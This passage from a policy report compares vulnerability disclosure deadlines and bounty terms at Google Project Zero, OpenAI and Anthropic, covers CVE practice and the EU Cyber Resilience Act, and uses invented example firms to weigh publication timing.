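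Project Zero abandoned the extra 30 days on November 13, 2026. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether the firm released a fix on day 10 or not at all. The limit falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Exceptions apply when attackers are already using the flaw, others have already published the details, or the firm asks for publication. Hardware flaws may occasionally get more time.

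The team's main reason is that AI tools make an attacker more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw on any given day. Over 90 days, the chance is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 9%. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, it becomes 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30. With these invented figures, a 30-day embargo with AI tools is riskier than a 90-day embargo without them.

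Project Zero also argues that attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack almost at once, so hiding the details for another month gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* likewise says that AI models are good at working backwards from a patch to the flaw.

The firms that receive most of Project Zero's reports objected to a sudden cut in its disclosure deadlines. They warned that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws, that firms might neglect more severe flaws reported by others, and that some firms might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero responded by phasing in the shorter deadlines. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly thinks maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies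 will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

Short deadlines are hardest to meet in long supply chains. The image flaw in OpenAI's forum involved libheif, Debian and Discourse, and then everyone who ran their own copy of Discourse. If the maintainers of a library use 20 days of a 30-day limit, everyone further down the chain has 10 days left to pass on the fix and install it. That may be enough for a supplier with automatic updates, but probably not for one that checks its components once a month.

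### What finders must agree to

OpenAI's bounty rules require finders to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises its release. The team aims to give authorisation within 90 days of receiving the report, but the rules don't cover what a finder may do if that time passes without an answer.

When OpenAI's bounty began in 2023, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that its secrecy requirement was "shortsighted". She said that the best researchers refuse such terms when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about flaws OpenAI chooses not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment.

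Some finders have avoided the bounty to keep the right to publish, though they may give up a reward by doing so. For example, a researcher who writes as requilence reported a ChatGPT flaw by email because the terms on Bugcrowd seemed to forbid discussing it even after a fix.

OpenAI has since become more open about publication. Its CVE policy of November 2025 asks finders to stay silent while OpenAI works on a fix and promises to agree on a timeline with them afterwards. The 90-day aim may also be new, or it may already have been in the rules that Moussouris criticised. In practice, Hacktron published a long account of the forum case within two months and removed a link at OpenAI's request. But Moussouris's main objection still applies, because a finder in the bounty has no clear right to publish a flaw that OpenAI decides not to fix.

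The Zero Day Initiative had more freedom over when to publish the Codex sandbox flaw because it had refused any bounty. Four days after Codex's maker rejected the report as out of scope, the Zero Day Initiative gave notice that it would publish. According to its timeline, it did so on April 28, 2026, 63 days after reporting the flaw. The only protection it could suggest was restricting use of the product.

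A promise to wait for a fix can also leave it unclear what counts as one. Another Codex flaw could expose the tokens that give access to users' GitHub code. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), OpenAI received the report on December 16, 2025, released an initial patch within a week and made further improvements by late January. OpenAI's wording, "a solution or sufficient mitigation", could describe either the initial patch or the later improvements.

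Anthropic says it fully supports finders' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's aim of 90 days. Anthropic does refer finders to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which may help if the parties can't agree.

By contrast, Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports to its own bounty that are submitted from December 1, 2026, and earn $10,000 or more. Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after issuing the reward. Finders can stay anonymous and propose edits. OpenAI's award to Hacktron would have been too small to qualify. A threshold based on money can therefore miss instructive flaws, particularly when a company deliberately doesn't pay for the supplier's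 part of the flaw.

### What AI companies promise their suppliers

When OpenAI finds a flaw in another firm's software, it doesn't commit to a publication date. It explained in June 2025 that AI systems would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. OpenAI called this policy an "intentionally developer-friendly stance".

OpenAI usually publishes only with the other firm's consent. However, OpenAI lists several grounds for going ahead without it:

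- there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw;
- the firm can't be reached, doesn't respond, or probably won't take appropriate action;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
- the law requires it.

These grounds give OpenAI a lot of discretion over when to publish. If it used Deskwell's software and Deskwell took three months to repair a flaw, OpenAI could conclude that Deskwell lacked diligence and publish the details, or it could wait for a year. Deskwell would know only that OpenAI preferred to publish with its consent.

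Anthropic sets target dates instead, and on November 16, 2026, it made them earlier. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with the older ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

| Target | Reports before January 1, 2027 | Reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
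| Publication of a critical or high-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic may add 14 days if the maintainers are making progress, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. It may share some details as soon as a patch is out, but it generally withholds the full technical account for 30 days after that. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw on January 4, 2027, and the maintainers release a patch on January 20, the full account should appear around February 19. If they release no patch and get no extension, Anthropic's target for publishing details is February 3. Patching early therefore gains time for the maintainers' users, which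 is no longer true under Project Zero's policy.

The two policies also differ on severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gets 15 more days. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets dates, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw by chance than a mild one. Its rule is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't help an overworked maintainer decide what to fix first.

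Judging by Anthropic's own figures, many maintainers will probably miss the new targets. By November 2, 2026, maintainers had responded to 71% of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but only 12% had a known patch. As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. The share with a known patch doubled in under six months, but the number of reported flaws without one grew from 1,499 to 4,458.

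Both snapshots are imprecise. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without having an outside firm check them, so some may be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals exclude duplicates and withdrawn findings, but the May total may include some. Even so, most such flaws would probably still be unpatched when a 30-day limit expired. Anthropic has already given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit.

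For each flaw, the dashboard also lists a hash, a string of characters that Anthropic computes from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash and hasn't changed it since. It doesn't prove the date of discovery, which comes from Anthropic's own records.

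VulnCheck, a security firm, noticed that some of the flaws on the list had patches older than Anthropic's report. In one case, a team called AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck treats this as a weakness in the record, but it also supports the shorter deadlines, because it shows that two teams using such tools do find the same flaws.

Anthropic asks suppliers to accept a deadline that it doesn't accept for itself. A maintainer with no staff has 30 days before Anthropic may publish a serious flaw, while someone who reports a serious flaw to Anthropic has to wait for written confirmation before publishing it. One defence of this difference is that Anthropic's hosted products hold other people's conversations, so publishing a flaw too early could do great harm, but the same is true of many suppliers.

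### Flaws that leave no public record

For most software, people can look up a published flaw by its CVE identifier. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers, usually for their own products, and OpenAI is one of them. It often reserves an identifier while working on the repair, gives the number to the finder, and publishes the record when it discloses the flaw.

OpenAI generally assigns identifiers only to important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes. For example, a Codex flaw that let a malicious page or file run code on a user's computer became CVE-2026-19590. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) shows that OpenAI received the report on June 2 and that the advisory appeared 100 days later, on September 10. Users needed that record because they had to install the update.

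OpenAI generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, and it assigns none for misconfigurations. This is somewhat reasonable, since users have nothing to install when OpenAI changes a server. But customers may want to know whether their data was exposed and for how long, and a supplier's other customers may have made the same mistake. If neither the company nor the finder publishes anything, these customers have no way to find out.

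Every flaw in the forum case has a record except OpenAI's. The libheif flaw has a CVE identifier, and Discourse published a GitHub Security Advisory, which has its own identifier. OpenAI's sign-in flaw was on its servers, and Hacktron calls it a misconfiguration. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes it for both reasons. The public knows about it only from Hacktron's article and a short statement to the press.

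Google issues identifiers on request for valid flaws within the scope of its numbering authorities. Larkfield could instead publish a dated notice, without an identifier, for each serious flaw on its servers. The notice should state which service was affected, when the exposure began and ended, and whether the logs show that anyone used the flaw.

The CVE programme had a funding scare in 2025. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a subsequent proposed amendment to a US defence bill that would put the programme under CISA by law. This would make the catalogue's future more secure, but it wouldn't oblige companies to list flaws in their hosted services.

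### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

EU law sets some deadlines that the parties can't negotiate. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to software and connected devices that firms supply commercially in the EU. The dates and duties below come from the text adopted in October 2024, so a company should check for later amendments before relying on them.

Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties start on September 11, 2026, and also cover products already on the market. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable,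 except that the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

A finder's report doesn't usually trigger these duties. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Reporting a flaw to the authorities doesn't end an embargo. The national team can delay passing the details to other countries' teams while coordinated disclosure is under way.

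Article 13 requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains the component, even if they are volunteers. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code where appropriate. These duties start on December 11, 2027, with most of the rest of the Act. Until then, telling a component's maintainers is a matter of good practice or contract.

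The Act covers only some hosted AI services. It covers remote processing if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed under its responsibility. Larkfield's phone app would count as a product, and so would the servers that answer the user's questions. A chat service that exists only as a website would probably fall outside the Act, although other EU rules, such as the NIS 2 Directive, may apply.

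The Act probably wouldn't cover the rented help centre either, because Deskwell designed it independently and the app works without it. But if Deskwell also sells copies of the software for customers to run themselves, those copies are products. Under the Act, Deskwell could then have to report attacks on those copies within 24 hours, but not identical attacks on the sites it hosts.

### The cost of publishing too early or too late

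Suppose Deskwell has 400 customers. It hosts help centres for 300 of them, including Larkfield, and the other 100 run the software on their own servers. The figures in this example are invented.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Vulnerable sites hosted by Deskwell | Vulnerable sites run by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The finder writes to Larkfield and Deskwell | 300 | 100 |
| March 2 | Larkfield narrows its tokens and cancels the old ones | 300 | 100 |
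| March 15 | Deskwell repairs the sites it hosts, and releases an update and an advisory | 0 | 100 |
| March 22 | Half of the other customers have updated | 0 | 50 |
| April 14 | The finder publishes full details, 30 days after the update | 0 | 15 |
| May 30 | 90 days have passed since the report | 0 | 10 |

Larkfield's private chats are safe from this route within a day. Its help centre still has the picture flaw, as do the other 399.

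One way to compare publication dates is to count site-days, the number of vulnerable sites multiplied by the days on which attackers could know how to attack them. If attackers understand the flaw on the day a patch comes out, as Project Zero now assumes, and customers update at a steady rate between the dates in the table, the schedule above gives about 1,850 site-days between March 15 and May 30.

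If the finder published everything on March 3 because Larkfield was already safe, attackers would have instructions for 400 sites 12 days before any customer had an update. This would add 400 × 12 = 4,800 site-days, bringing the total to about 6,650. Some customers might switch off picture uploads after reading the article, which would reduce the total. Deskwell could get most of that benefit without describing the flaw, by advising customers to switch off uploads.

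Now suppose Deskwell releases the update on March 15 but doesn't mention security until May 30. Customers have no reason to hurry, so perhaps 70 of the 100 are still vulnerable on April 14 and 40 on May 30. That comes to about 5,100 site-days, nearly three times as many as with an advisory.

The case against silence depends heavily on how quickly attackers read patches. If no attackers noticed the quiet update, silence would do almost no harm until May 30, and Deskwell would look prudent. That assumption was more reasonable a few years ago. The undocumented libheif fix shows another danger of silence, since an advisory might have prompted Debian to pass the fix on.

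The timing of a full technical article is a separate question from the timing of an advisory. In the example, delaying the article until April 14 gives another 85 customers time to update, which helps if some attackers lack the skill or time to study the patch themselves. If Deskwell hosted every site, customers would not need to install anything, and the finder could publish on March 15.

### The order of events in the forum case

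Hacktron's timeline lists the report to OpenAI before the one to Discourse on the same day, though rootxharsh and colleagues give no hour for the second. Discourse needed about two days longer than OpenAI to prepare its fix. During that time, OpenAI's accounts were protected while other Discourse forums remained unprotected.

The researchers could have written to Discourse as soon as they controlled the forum, since its flaw put far more organisations at risk. The delay was at most about 19 hours and probably did little harm. Telling OpenAI first was also understandable, because the researchers had found that the forum's sign-in exposed people's accounts.

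Discourse and Hacktron published on a better schedule than either of the bad ones above. Discourse promptly released an advisory with instructions for people who ran their own copies. Hacktron's article is dated September 13, 47 days after the advisory and 50 after the first report. That is well within OpenAI's 90 days and longer than the 30-day wait that Anthropic now plans after a patch.

Disclosure of the libheif flaw was harder to coordinate because so many other products used the library. Discourse's advisory protected its own customers, but it also gave attackers a reason to try the same pictures on other products. Discourse could hardly have waited for every other user of libheif to patch. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could have warned some of them while Discourse prepared its fix, though none appears in the researchers' timeline.

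### Terms for Larkfield

Larkfield can't promise a finder that Deskwell will agree to a date, but it can avoid holding up publication itself. Its rules might say:

> You may tell anyone who can fix a flaw about it at any time. You may publish our part once we have repaired it, or 30 days after your report if we have not. We ask you to leave out anything that would help someone attack another firm's system until that firm has released a fix, or until a deadline of at least 30 days has passed. If attacks have begun, we will agree on an earlier date with you once you contact us. We will publish a dated notice of every serious flaw, even if it has no CVE identifier.

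The 30 days match what Anthropic will ask of others for serious flaws. Larkfield may find this uncomfortable when a repair is difficult. It could ask the finder for two more weeks, but it should have to give a reason.

Disclosing one part of a flaw can reveal the other. If Larkfield announced on March 2, when it finished its own repair, that its help-centre tokens had opened private chats, attackers might look for the same mistake at Deskwell's other customers, whose help centres were still vulnerable. Larkfield should therefore hold its notice until March 15.
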